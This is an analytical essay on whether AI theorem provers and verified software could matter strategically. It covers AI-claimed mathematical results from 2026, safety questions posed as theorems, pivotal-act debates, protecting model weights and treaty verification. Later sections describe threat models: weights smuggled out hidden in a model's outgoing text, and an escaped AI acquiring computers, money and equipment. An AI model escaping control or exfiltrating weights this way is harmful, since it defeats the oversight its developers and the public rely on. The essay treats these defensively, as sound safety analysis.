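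Verified software might help some systems much sooner than others. A company that runs a website in its own data centre can replace a component in an afternoon, so it might benefit soon after the proof exists. Hospitals and power companies keep equipment for decades, so their transition could take just as long, while attackers' AI improves every few months. The systems people most want to protect may therefore be among the last to become safer.

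The past is a poor guide to how much AI will help attackers. Mandiant's and Verizon's figures are mainly about 2025, before Mythos Preview came out, and Kutscher says Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

### Who is paying for verified software

The length of the transition depends partly on what investors fund, and they have mainly funded tools that find proofs. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up &Truth has raised $70 million to automate verification. Its chief scientist is Ilya Sergey, who formalised the Move borrow checker. Harmonic has raised $295 million. Its agent, Aristotle, can now work on C programs and Verilog chip designs, and chipmakers including Nvidia are testing it. According to Metz, the start-ups Axiom and Logical Intelligence have similar plans, as do Anthropic and OpenAI.

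DARPA is trying the same methods on the rules of financial markets. The Vanguard USA's *DARPA IMR program targets weaknesses in market designs* describes a 32-month programme, Intrinsic Market Resilience, for which research teams were submitting proposals in late 2026. The programme targets trading that follows a market's rules but disrupts the market, such as creating an artificial shortage of electricity. DARPA cites the California energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, which involved fake power transactions and cost an estimated $40 billion to $45 billion.

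In a preliminary study, researchers used public filings to write a formal model of about a tenth of the Nasdaq stock exchange's order processing. They conjectured that the list of open orders contains only orders that can be carried out, but an automated reasoning program found counterexamples. The researchers then banned one unusual use of a type of order and proved the conjecture for the repaired rules. Nasdaq and its regulators would still have to adopt the repair for the exchange itself to change. By the last phase of the new programme, DARPA wants teams to prove or refute 95% of the conjectures they test.

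The US Energy Department's AI security research for the power grid focuses on detecting attacks and keeping equipment running during them. ExecutiveGov reports that one of its projects located cyber threats with 95% accuracy and cut data preparation from about two months to a few hours. Detectors are probably easier to adopt than verified software because a utility can add one without replacing its old controllers. A detector can also catch an intruder who has a stolen password. But a detector that finds 95% of threats still misses one in twenty, and an attacker can keep trying.

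HACMS paid engineers to put verified software into existing aircraft. Much of the new money is for making proofs cheaper, but the 400 visits to substations also need funding.

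## What settling mathematical questions would change

A prover can also work on mathematics for its own sake. Unlike verified software, a theorem doesn't have to be installed, but it changes nothing outside mathematics until somebody acts on it. Some proofs establish only that a statement is true or false, while others contain an algorithm that people can run or ideas that mathematicians can use on other problems.

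Even a proof that supplies an algorithm may change very little. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena proved that a computer can always decide quickly whether a number is prime, and gave a method for doing so. Hardly any software uses their method, because programmers already had a faster test that relies on random choices. One round of that test wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so the probability that forty rounds all accept it is at most 4⁻⁴⁰, less than one in 10²⁴.

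### P versus NP

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. Whether every problem in NP is also in P has been an open question since 1971. Finding a Lean proof of at most a given length is in NP, so part of the question is whether finding such proofs is fundamentally harder than checking them.

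Nearly all specialists believe that P and NP differ, and a proof would change almost nothing in practice. Programmers already treat NP-complete problems as hard, and cryptographers already assume something stronger than P ≠ NP, which means only that some problems in NP have hard cases. Encryption needs problems that are hard nearly every time and that a phone can generate at random, together with their secret answers. Nobody knows how to prove that such problems exist, even assuming P ≠ NP.

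A proof that P = NP might give no usable algorithm. In the 1970s Leonid Levin described a program that runs every possible program side by side, gives the shorter ones more time, and checks whatever they produce. If P = NP, Levin's program already finds solutions to NP problems in polynomial time. But if the shortest fast program is 1,000 bits long, Levin's is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰¹) times slower than that program.

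Even an explicit algorithm could be too slow to be useful. If it takes n¹⁰⁰ steps to find an n-bit secret key, a 256-bit key would require 256¹⁰⁰ = 2⁸⁰⁰ steps, while trying every possible key takes only 2²⁵⁶. An algorithm that takes n³ steps would need about 17 million, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second.

An algorithm that quickly solved every problem in NP would break public-key cryptography, in which a user publishes one key and keeps a matching one secret. Finding the secret key is a problem in NP because anyone can quickly check a guess against the public key. The same algorithm would also find a Lean proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, which would make provers unnecessary. This answer to P versus NP would change the strategic situation, but hardly any specialist expects it.

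A proof that P and NP differ looks less remote than it did. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns formulas built from additions and multiplications. For a table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate determinants of large tables efficiently. The conjecture implies that they cannot do the same for permanents with additions and multiplications alone. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that Anthropic's proof requires circuits of size at least

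exp(c (log n)^(4/3))

for an n × n table, where c is a positive constant. This grows faster than any power of n but much more slowly than the roughly 2ⁿ operations of the best known method.

Three independent checkers accepted Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, but there is no public record of a complete review by mathematicians. VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP, but Aaronson, a complexity theorist, said after these results that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. Such a proof would not change how banks and browsers encrypt data.

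### Factoring and lattices

RSA, a widely used form of public-key encryption, relies on large numbers being hard to factor. The public key contains the product of two secret primes. A computer can factor 3,233 into 53 × 61 instantly, but typical RSA keys use products of more than 600 digits. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a proof of P ≠ NP would not prove it, because factoring could still be one of the easy problems in NP.

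A proof that factoring is hard would reassure people who already rely on its difficulty. A fast factoring algorithm would immediately let attackers forge signatures and read encrypted messages, including ones they recorded years ago. Defenders would need years to replace the encryption in old equipment, so a prover that found such an algorithm would help attackers first unless its operators kept the result secret until defenders were ready.

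Peter Shor's factoring algorithm of 1994 had a large practical effect even though nobody had a machine that could run it on real keys. It needs a large quantum computer. Governments and companies responded by developing encryption that such a computer should not be able to break, including ML-KEM, the standard that Microsoft has verified in SymCrypt. ML-KEM relies on equations of the form

b = As + e (mod q)

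The table A and the list b are public, s is the secret, and e is a list of small random errors. Anyone could find s with school algebra if not for the errors, which make the task a version of the closest vector problem. That problem is to find the point nearest to b in a lattice, a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions.

thezvi relays OpenAI's description of one of the ten results it announced in August 2026 as a proof that the closest vector problem is hard even to approximate within a factor that grows as a power of the dimension n. The complexity theorist Henry Yuen was impressed that the proof did not need an unproved assumption like the Unique Games Conjecture (*On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen, 2026).

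This does not make ML-KEM safer. The theorem shows that lattice problems are hard for some lattices, while ML-KEM uses randomly generated ones. The theoretical guarantees for lattice encryption also concern approximation factors larger than √n, and Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev showed in 2004 that a hardness result of this kind almost certainly cannot reach √n. Cryptographers trust ML-KEM mainly because many people have tried to break it and failed.

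A fast algorithm would matter far more. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen claimed to have found a fast quantum algorithm for solving some versions of the equation above. Other researchers found a mistake eight days later. A prover and a proof checker would be very useful while such a claim is being checked, since accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one could do serious harm.

### Acting on a conjecture before its proof

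Physicists use Yang–Mills theory because its predictions match their measurements. Hindustan Times reports that many of them think it matters little whether the theory is mathematically sound, a question OpenAI claims to have partly settled. Similarly, *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi) lists a fast way to calculate square roots modulo a prime without random choices as one use of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, but programs already calculate them quickly with random choices.

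A rough formula shows how much this limits the value of a proof. If a company acts as though a conjecture is true, believes it with probability p, and would lose L if it were false, then learning the truth in advance is worth at most about

(1 − p) × L

If a mathematical statement has a 99% chance of being true, and relying on it would lose $100 million if it were false, the expected loss is $1 million. If the chance is 60%, the expected loss is $40 million. Proofs are worth most where experts are unsure, or where they are confident and wrong, although in the second case nobody knows beforehand that a proof is worth paying for.

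Some results from autumn 2026 seem to be surprises of this kind. In October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard problem in logic with n variables needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ greater than 0. Computer scientists had long used it to show that other algorithms could not get much faster. A disproof would remove those limits without supplying the faster algorithms. It also would not show that P = NP, because an algorithm taking 2^√n steps would be enough to disprove the hypothesis, and 2^√n still grows faster than any power of n. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reported that independent researchers were still examining the claim.

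Matrix multiplication is the other example. The usual method multiplies two n × n tables of numbers in about n³ steps. OpenAI claims that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or about n^2.25 steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. If the proof holds, they were wrong and can stop looking for a method that gets close to n² steps.

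Because AI systems spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, a faster method could in principle save a great deal of money. For matrices with n = 10,000 rows and columns, n³ is 10¹² and n^2.25 is only 10⁹. But these figures leave out how much work each step takes. If the new method needed, hypothetically, a million times n^2.25 operations, it would be faster than the usual one only for matrices with more than 10⁸ rows and columns, or 10¹⁶ entries. According to an explanation that thezvi reproduces, nobody has yet found a case in which the method is faster in practice.

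### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The open question was whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite velocity in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) says that it can. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and produced an example, a vortex that shrinks and speeds up while its total energy stays finite. Formalising and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours, and the written version is 165 pages long.

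Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that the result covers statements C and D of the official problem. Both allow a smooth outside force, so proving them does not by itself settle whether solutions can break down without one.

Lean accepted the formal proof. Hansen's team found that it differs from the written proof but still thinks it probably solves the problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize, said the problem had "apparently" been solved, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. The prize rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, as NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?* explains. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem themselves, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and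 ideas, which OpenAI denies. The dispute is about credit and does not affect whether the theorem is true.

There is no documented case of an engineer changing a design because of the result. The fluid equations treat water as continuous, but water consists of molecules and cannot reach infinite velocity, so the theorem identifies a situation in which the equations stop describing water. Aircraft designers and weather forecasters use approximate solutions, which they compare with measurements, and did so for decades without knowing the answer.

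### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the largest claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis would lower that bound to 1/2.

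Lean had checked about 42% of the main results. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said an independent advisory group had confirmed the results, but Mediafax reports that the group said its involvement was not a validation.

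Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain possibly serious errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he worries most about the results without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders cannot tell which kinds of problem it handles well.

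Unclear writing has slowed the checking of the results. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

Mathematicians got much further with an internal OpenAI model's eight-page proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical exceptions to a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. They understood the proof well enough to improve it within weeks. 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) recounts that Bill Banks of the University of Missouri wrote a detailed 19-page account, Bryce Kerr found a six-page version, and Ben Green of Oxford reduced it to five.

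In another case, Ryan Williams and Or Zamir noticed that OpenAI's later paper on matrix multiplication relied on a new lower bound that the company had not announced. The bound applies to circuits that detect duplicates in a list. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that such a circuit would need at least n(log n)ᵃ gates for some positive a, while earlier bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to n. Specialists have yet to confirm this. The result might matter for P versus NP, where progress depends on better lower bounds, but it would not change how computers are built.

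So far the practical effects are mostly on mathematicians and AI companies. thezvi passes on an AI-generated list of applications that runs from fusion research to portable body scanners, but the list is no evidence that anyone has built them. The most visible strategic effect is on competition between the companies, and it depends little on what the theorems are about. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars of computing power on the Millennium Prize Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

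### Theorems and concepts

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis argues that people who count solved problems misjudge what mathematics is for. He uses his own career as an example. He won recognition for solving a classical conjecture, but he thinks his better work was the two definitions that made the solution possible. Once he had the right definitions, the theorems were straightforward.

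Bessis argues that mathematicians rewarded theorems because a hard theorem was reliable evidence of a new concept. A person could hardly solve a famous problem without finding a better way to think about it. But an AI system can produce a correct proof that leaves nobody thinking any differently. Bessis says such a proof adds nothing to the mathematics that people can build on, even if Lean accepts it. His nightmare scenario was a company spending billions of dollars on a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though he did not expect exactly this to happen. The proof that Alpöge announced in November is more than eight times as long as the one Bessis imagined.

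One reply is that people can use a theorem without understanding its proof, much as programmers use a library without reading its code. The number theorist Dongryul Kim says that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture spared him some technical complications in his own work. He also doubts that anybody understands the proof, and 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reports that it has not yet been checked, so he is relying on a result that could still turn out to be wrong. He would not have that worry with a Lean proof. Bessis himself accepts that unintelligible formal proofs may still have significant value. Another reply is that a machine's proof can be a starting point for human understanding, as Green's five pages show.

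I think Bessis is right about what mathematicians lose, but his argument matters less for users who only need to know that a statement is true. An engineer who wants to know that a program never leaks a key doesn't need an elegant proof. His argument matters more where researchers still lack the right definitions, because a prover trained only on whether Lean accepts its proofs gets no reward for a concept that people find illuminating.

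### Safety questions stated as theorems

Researchers can already state some questions about safe AI as theorems. One that they have proved concerns the off switch. Suppose a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U, which the robot does not know exactly. If it acts, the expected value is E[U]. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. It can also let the person decide. A person who knows U will allow the action only when U is positive, which gives an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0,

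E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting is worth 2 on average and letting the person decide is worth 6. A robot whose goal is the person's good therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published this analysis in 2017, along with a more general treatment of people who make mistakes.

Lean could check the inequality in a few lines, and a prover that does not model people could prove it easily. But the proof did not settle what to build. Real people do not know U and often misjudge it, and when they do, the robot may do better by ignoring them. The theorem also assumes that the robot's goal is U, and nobody knows how to reliably train a system to have that goal.

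One candidate, still open, comes from the Alignment Research Center, which wants to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so that people can notice when it starts behaving the same way for a different reason. In 2025 its researcher Eric Neyman published a conjecture about reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits without losing information. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. A random output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a random circuit should have about 2ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros and produce outputs that do too. If a circuit had no such input, that would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something about its structure explained it.

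The conjecture is that such an explanation always exists. More exactly, it is that some fast checking program accepts at least one short explanation for every circuit with no such input, but accepts none for 99% of random circuits. A proof would encourage the group to continue, while a disproof would suggest that some striking behaviour has no short explanation, and the group might have to change its plans.

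A proof that explanations exist for the behaviour of random circuits might not show how to find them, and it might not apply to trained neural networks, which are not random circuits. Even with an explanation of a network's behaviour, people would still have to decide whether that behaviour is acceptable. The proof might save a few researchers years of work on the wrong approach, but no company could use it to determine which AI system is safe to build.

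Researchers have neither a formal statement nor a proof for the questions that would decide this. They would need a definition of deception that a checker could apply to a network's weights, or a definition of what people would want on reflection. Yudkowsky has imagined a theorem whose proof would save the world, but nobody has stated such a theorem.

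## Whether a prover could be strategically decisive

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI system could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everybody. Yudkowsky said that if a system could perform a pivotal act just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, building it would "immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research". He expected such a system to be a lot easier to build than one that pursues goals in the world, but he did not claim to know how to build it safely, and he thought humanity would still be in danger once it existed.

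As an example of a case where the condition held, Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence as soon as someone gave them a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture. The shallow prover he considered possible might then be enough to save the world. In this story, the proof makes the world safer only because the aliens give a superintelligence in exchange for it.

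Without aliens, somebody has to use the theorem to stop careless developers. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a few developers would have AGI for three months to two years, and that too many others would then have it for all of them to hold back. His usual example of an act powerful enough to prevent this is releasing self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He uses the example to show how much power such a "pivotal act" needs, and doesn't want anyone to do it. He says the act he has in mind would be easier to align but just as far outside mainstream politics. He sets a very low standard for safety by comparison, saying in his essay for MIRI that he would accept a system that performed a pivotal engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

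Ngo suggested using AI to speed up alignment research instead. Yudkowsky replied that this was more dangerous than designing nanomachines, because the system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. A prover without human models could not do the latter. Yudkowsky liked the idea of limiting what a system thinks about. He expected the first workable alignment method to consist almost entirely of keeping the system from thinking about topics that it doesn't need and that are close to dangerous inventions.

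### Why nobody can state the theorem

In a public question session in March 2022, a reader asked whether a prover could find an optimisation method that provably never creates other optimisers that defeat its purpose. Such a theorem would be purely mathematical, so the prover would not need any information about people or even about the universe. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) had listed Yudkowsky, his colleague Nate Soares, Ngo and Shah among the people who would answer questions in the session.

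The reply was that the hard part is writing the theorem down. Let d be a description of the world that gives the outcome of every possible action, let U be a score for outcomes, and let f be an optimiser, which takes d and chooses an action. A first attempt at a safety theorem might be that there is an f such that, for every description d and every action a,

U(d(f(d))) ≥ U(d(a))

This means that f always chooses the best action. If there are finitely many actions, the proof is trivial, because f can try them all and return the one with the highest score, but proving the theorem doesn't make anyone safer.

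A better theorem might say that f finds a good enough action with limited computing. That would be much harder to prove, and people would still have to supply d and U. Nobody knows the exact laws of the universe. Even if somebody did, an optimiser would need a simpler description to work with, and calculating the consequences of each action in it would be difficult. Defining U would mean stating mathematically which outcomes are good. Anyone who could do all this would have solved most of the alignment problem and could probably describe a safe system directly.

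Another answer used the simple-sounding task of putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. The system would have to invent the technology for this without destroying the world. According to the answer, anyone who could state a theorem guaranteeing this would have done "250% of the work" of aligning an AGI.

The answers did not rule out that some simple mathematical question is central to a pivotal act. But if people were close to finding such a question, researchers would be arguing that a particular conjecture was the only remaining obstacle and working out how to formalise it. Nobody seemed to be doing this.

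Even narrow theorems about neural networks can be hard to prove. A researcher at Anthropic who had studied software verification offered $1,000 for a proof of how much a network's estimated probability of a handwritten digit could change if one pixel changed by the smallest possible amount. The network recognises digits with at least 99% accuracy, and the proof could not consist of running it. A prover might well find such a proof, but the result would still be about one pixel, and people can state it precisely only because pixels are numbers.

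### Garrabrant's hope and Shah's reply

In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant claimed that developers might be able to build a powerful system that works on science and mathematics without human models, that it might be safer than the alternatives, and that it might be enough to save the world. He thought the probability of all three being true was high enough to deserve a lot of attention.

Garrabrant doubted that inspectors could tell legitimate reasoning about people from manipulation, but developers may not need them to. Developers only need a boundary that excludes all dangerous reasoning and allows enough useful reasoning to get humanity through the dangerous period. A system that thinks only about better transistors, brain scanners and quantum computers might fall within such a boundary, and an inspector might notice if it started thinking about anything else.

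His system would invent things, so it could do more than a prover, but he offered only one plan for using it, and he called that plan silly. The system would work out how to turn Jupiter into a computer, and people would use the computer to simulate human deliberation about what to do next. He worried that any concrete plan would distract from the open question of what to do with such a system. He also accepted that the method only postpones part of the problem, since human values have to shape the future at some point.

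Shah was slightly more pessimistic about each part of the claim. With invented numbers, if there is a 30% chance that developers can build the system, a 50% chance that it is safer and a 10% chance that it is enough, the chance of all three is 1.5%. How much effort the system deserves depends on the alternatives. Somebody who thinks human oversight has a 50% chance of working will prefer to improve oversight, while somebody who gives it a 1% chance may prefer the system without human models. Shah and Garrabrant disagreed mainly about how likely oversight was to work. Once Shah considered the need for a plan, he thought oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work as the system without human models.

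Shah had made a more detailed case in comments on *Thoughts on Human Models*. The announcement of their debate, *Scott and Rohin doublecrux on AI with human models* (2021), mentions his disagreement in those comments, and he stood by them at the debate. He argued that a useful system needs a lot of information about what people want. Each bit of this information halves the number of behaviours the system might settle on, so developers who withhold it end up with a less useful system. This strategy is viable only if nobody else builds a more useful and more dangerous system first.

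Shah saw two ways that could happen. Governments and companies around the world could agree to hold back, or one developer could get far enough ahead to carry out a pivotal act before anyone caught up. In the second case, the system would have to help its operators take control of the situation without being able to predict how society would react. People would therefore have to come up with the plan, and the system could contribute only a narrow power, such as a new technology. Shah thought this was very unlikely to succeed, though he said his only strong reason was intuition.

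One reader of the 2019 essay thought its supporters had roughly this in mind. The system would supply a technology such as uploading, and its owners would use the extra time to work out what to do about human values. This plan answers the worry that a system without human models would be useless, but leaves the planning to people.

There is little sign in late 2026 that any developer is far enough ahead in theorem proving to be strategically decisive, since Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs that VP ≠ VNP on the same day. One conjecture is a poor measure of a company's overall lead, but the same-day release makes a long lead in mathematics look unlikely.

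### What people could do with a prover's results

Proofs and verified programs affect other developers only if people act on them. The table compares five possible plans.

| Plan | What the prover's output does by itself | Who has to act on it | Would it stop others from building dangerous AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harden infrastructure | Establishes that a program meets its specification | Owners, engineers and regulators | No |
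| Earn money and spend it on oversight of AI research | Nothing until somebody sells it or trades on it | Investors, then governments | Only if governments ban the research and enforce the ban |
| Break cryptography | Gives its holder a way to read secrets and forge signatures | An intelligence service | Perhaps for a while, through spying or sabotage |
| Protect model weights | Establishes that one barrier around the weights works as specified | AI developers | It would stop some thieves, but not developers who train their own models |
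| Verify an AI treaty | Establishes that monitoring software follows the agreed rules | Governments, chipmakers and inspectors | Yes, if the main powers sign and inspectors can find the chips |

Hardened infrastructure is the easiest case to judge. Verified software in every substation would make the power grid harder to attack, whether attackers or defenders came out ahead overall. It would not affect a careless company training a dangerous model in another country.

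### Money and broken codes

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a forum post written in response to Yudkowsky's conditional, tries to supply the missing plan. A group would use a prover to earn $100 billion or more by solving formally defined problems in fields such as finance, computer science, nuclear energy and materials science. It would then use the money to fund an international intelligence agency that watches for dangerous AI research. The agency would persuade researchers to stop and would help governments enforce a ban.

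The sums are large but comparable to government spending on intelligence. The post puts the annual budget of the US National Security Agency at $10 billion and that of the CIA at $15 billion, so $100 billion would pay for both for four years. The author had called an earlier version of the plan stupid, to encourage readers to improve it.

One reader objected that this was two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it. Many clever people already try to make money with AI, and the reader thought a billionaire or a government was a more likely source of funds than a group of safety researchers. The author agreed, and added that a rich backer could pay for the agency without waiting for a prover. The prover would then not be essential to the plan.

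Another reader warned that thieves would try very hard to copy a machine that could earn so much. The author proposed keeping it in a shielded room with no internet connection, and admitted that this might not stop a government.

The author had spent much less time on how the agency would stop anyone. The agency would need recognition from governments, influence over major states' projects and an agreement to hold the world's computing power at its current level. Otherwise, individuals could eventually do dangerous research in their garages. The post suggests supplying advanced chips only to closely monitored cloud companies. All of this is diplomacy and law enforcement, which a prover that knows nothing about people can't help with.

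The post also proposes that the agency use the prover to attack common forms of encryption and find unknown software flaws. A fast way to break public-key cryptography would be the most powerful result in the table that a prover could produce on its own. An agency that kept it secret could learn who was training which models and perhaps sabotage some of them. But once its targets noticed, they could restore their files from backups, disconnect their computers or change their encryption. The sabotage would have to continue for as long as the danger lasted.

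A method for breaking encryption could also make the situation worse, because if it leaked, thieves could use it to get into the companies that were trying to keep dangerous models secure. A team that wanted to protect those models would rather have a proof that its encryption was safe.

### Protecting model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable computers without paying to train it, and can train it further for other purposes. In a group chat with anonymous participants in September 2021, Yudkowsky worried that China or France might steal the first AGI and run it with more computing power. He thought if 150 employees knew how a system worked, and every system administrator could reach its code, its secrets would inevitably get out.

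Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published a study of this problem in 2024. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, including hacking, physical break-ins, bribery and extortion. They also defined five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations. They concluded that protecting weights against such attackers would take much more investment over several years.

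One defence suits a prover particularly well. Weights are large files, so a developer can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. Anthropic introduced controls of this kind in May 2025. Suppose that a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. At 10,000 bytes a second, copying them takes

10¹² / 10⁴ = 10⁸ seconds

or a little over three years. The specification could be that no more than 36 million bytes leave in any hour. It doesn't mention people, and a prover could verify the small program that enforces it.

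A limit that low might work for a model that only a few researchers use, but a popular model might send its customers 50 gigabytes of text a day. If a thief could replace all of that text with pieces of the weights, copying the weights would take 20 days. The developer can check outgoing text for hidden data, but nobody has fully specified what hidden data looks like. The proof also wouldn't cover an employee stealing a disk or a manager being tricked into raising the limit.

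Secure weights would protect whatever lead the first developer had, but they would not stop another company from training its own model. That protection matters a great deal if others catch up as quickly as Yudkowsky expected. His window of up to two years assumes that nobody steals the system on the first day. He also wanted developers to stop publishing their methods, because competitors can use published research to catch up without stealing anything.

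### Checking compliance with a treaty

A treaty is the only plan in the table that aims directly at all developers. Its main technical problem is that governments might cheat, since a data centre that trains a banned model looks much like one that does permitted work.

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how AI models are trained. Each AI chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which training run each fingerprint came from. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of that run to see whether they got the same weights.

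Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a government used 1% of its declared chips for a banned run, and inspectors checked 300 at random, the chance that they would find at least one of the cheating chips is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This works only for chips the inspectors know about. If a government hid a whole data centre, its chips would not be sampled, so a treaty would also need records of who makes and buys chips.

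Two more recent proposals, both from 2025, add other safeguards. James Petrie and colleagues described a security processor that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case and enforce agreed rules about what the chip may do. Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed that governments combine six largely independent methods of verification, so that a cheat who defeated one would still have to get past the others. The methods range from security features in the chips to protection for whistle-blowers.

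A prover could verify the software inside such a processor, for example by proving that the chip cannot run for more than an hour without recording a fingerprint and that nobody can alter the record afterwards. Formal proofs are unusually useful between two governments that don't trust each other, because each could check the same proof with its own kernel, on its own computers, without relying on the other side or on the AI system that found the proof.

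The two governments would still have to check that the chips in the data centre matched the design in the proof. A factory could add a hidden circuit, and an owner could open the case. The governments would also have to agree on what to ban. A limit on computing power is easy to write into a specification, but developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a limit that was strict enough one year could be too loose a few years later.

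A prover would remove one obstacle to a treaty, and probably not the largest. If two governments wanted an agreement but each feared that the other would tamper with the monitoring software, a proof could help make the agreement possible. It would make no difference if either government didn't want an agreement.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* similarly concludes that finding proofs and building software to specification are powerful but probably not pivotal.

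### Useful without being decisive

Some safety researchers reject the search for a single decisive act. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that many people and institutions could move humanity onto a safer path through many separate acts. This would take more coordination than one group acting alone, but it might be more practical and would involve less extreme risks. Verified software, better weight security and a treaty could each be part of such a process, though none is enough on its own.

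One critic of this view replied that AGI destroys the world by default, and that a smooth process with no major deliberate action would not prevent it. The critic thought that general doubts about heroic acts are weak evidence on whether this situation needs one.

The disagreement is partly about how valuable a delay would be. In one discussion of the term "pivotal", a participant argued that destroying every chip factory in the world would not qualify, because people would rebuild them within a generation and face the same danger again. Another replied that if AI was otherwise going to kill everybody within six months to two years, he would call a ten-year delay pivotal, because it would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve the alignment problem.

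A simple model shows when smaller gains matter. Suppose that researchers need T years to make advanced AI safe, and that in each of those years there is a chance h of an AI catastrophe. The chance of getting through is

(1 − h)ᵀ

If h is 20% and T is five years, the chance is about 33%. If better defences cut h to 15%, the chance rises to 44%, even though careless developers are still at work and the danger continues every year. With h still at 20%, a mathematical result that saved the researchers one year would raise the chance to about 41% (0.8⁴).

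The same improvement is worth almost nothing if the danger is severe enough. If h is 95%, the chance of lasting five years is about one in three million, and cutting h to 90% raises it only to one in 100,000. Yudkowsky's demand for a decisive act makes sense if the danger is close to this level once several developers have AGI. Shah, who would rather cut the risk in half with a plan that is likely to work, evidently thinks the danger is much lower, and facts about theorem provers can't settle which of them is right.

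Yudkowsky puts some value on delay. In the 2021 chat he said that it was better for the world to end a year later than immediately, and that if researchers found a breakthrough in alignment, they would need time to use it. But he also asked what the point of another two years would be if everybody died at the end of them. Extra time is therefore worth more if researchers are making progress during it.

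Partial defences could also limit the damage from an attack by an AI system. A system that escaped from its developer would need computers to run on and money to pay for them, and to do physical harm it would need access to equipment. Verified isolation between customers in a data centre could make it harder to take over more computers. A verified gate in front of circuit breakers could stop an intruder from causing a blackout, much as seL4 kept the red team inside the drone's camera software. Each barrier would give people more time to notice the attack and switch things off.

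These defences would work best against a system only somewhat better than human attackers. They would do less against one that got what it needed by persuading people, and very little against one that could invent a weapon no specification covered. They would still help against a range of dangerous systems, and developers will probably build the less capable ones first.

### What competition does to a restricted system

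A prover can do defensive work of this kind even if it knows about people. A company that wants to verify the security of its model weights will use whatever system finds the proof fastest, and in 2026 that is a general model. A developer who removes a system's ability to model people ends up with a less capable system and fewer customers, because the system can't also write emails or advise patients. Competitors can sell one model for all these jobs and spend the income on training the next.

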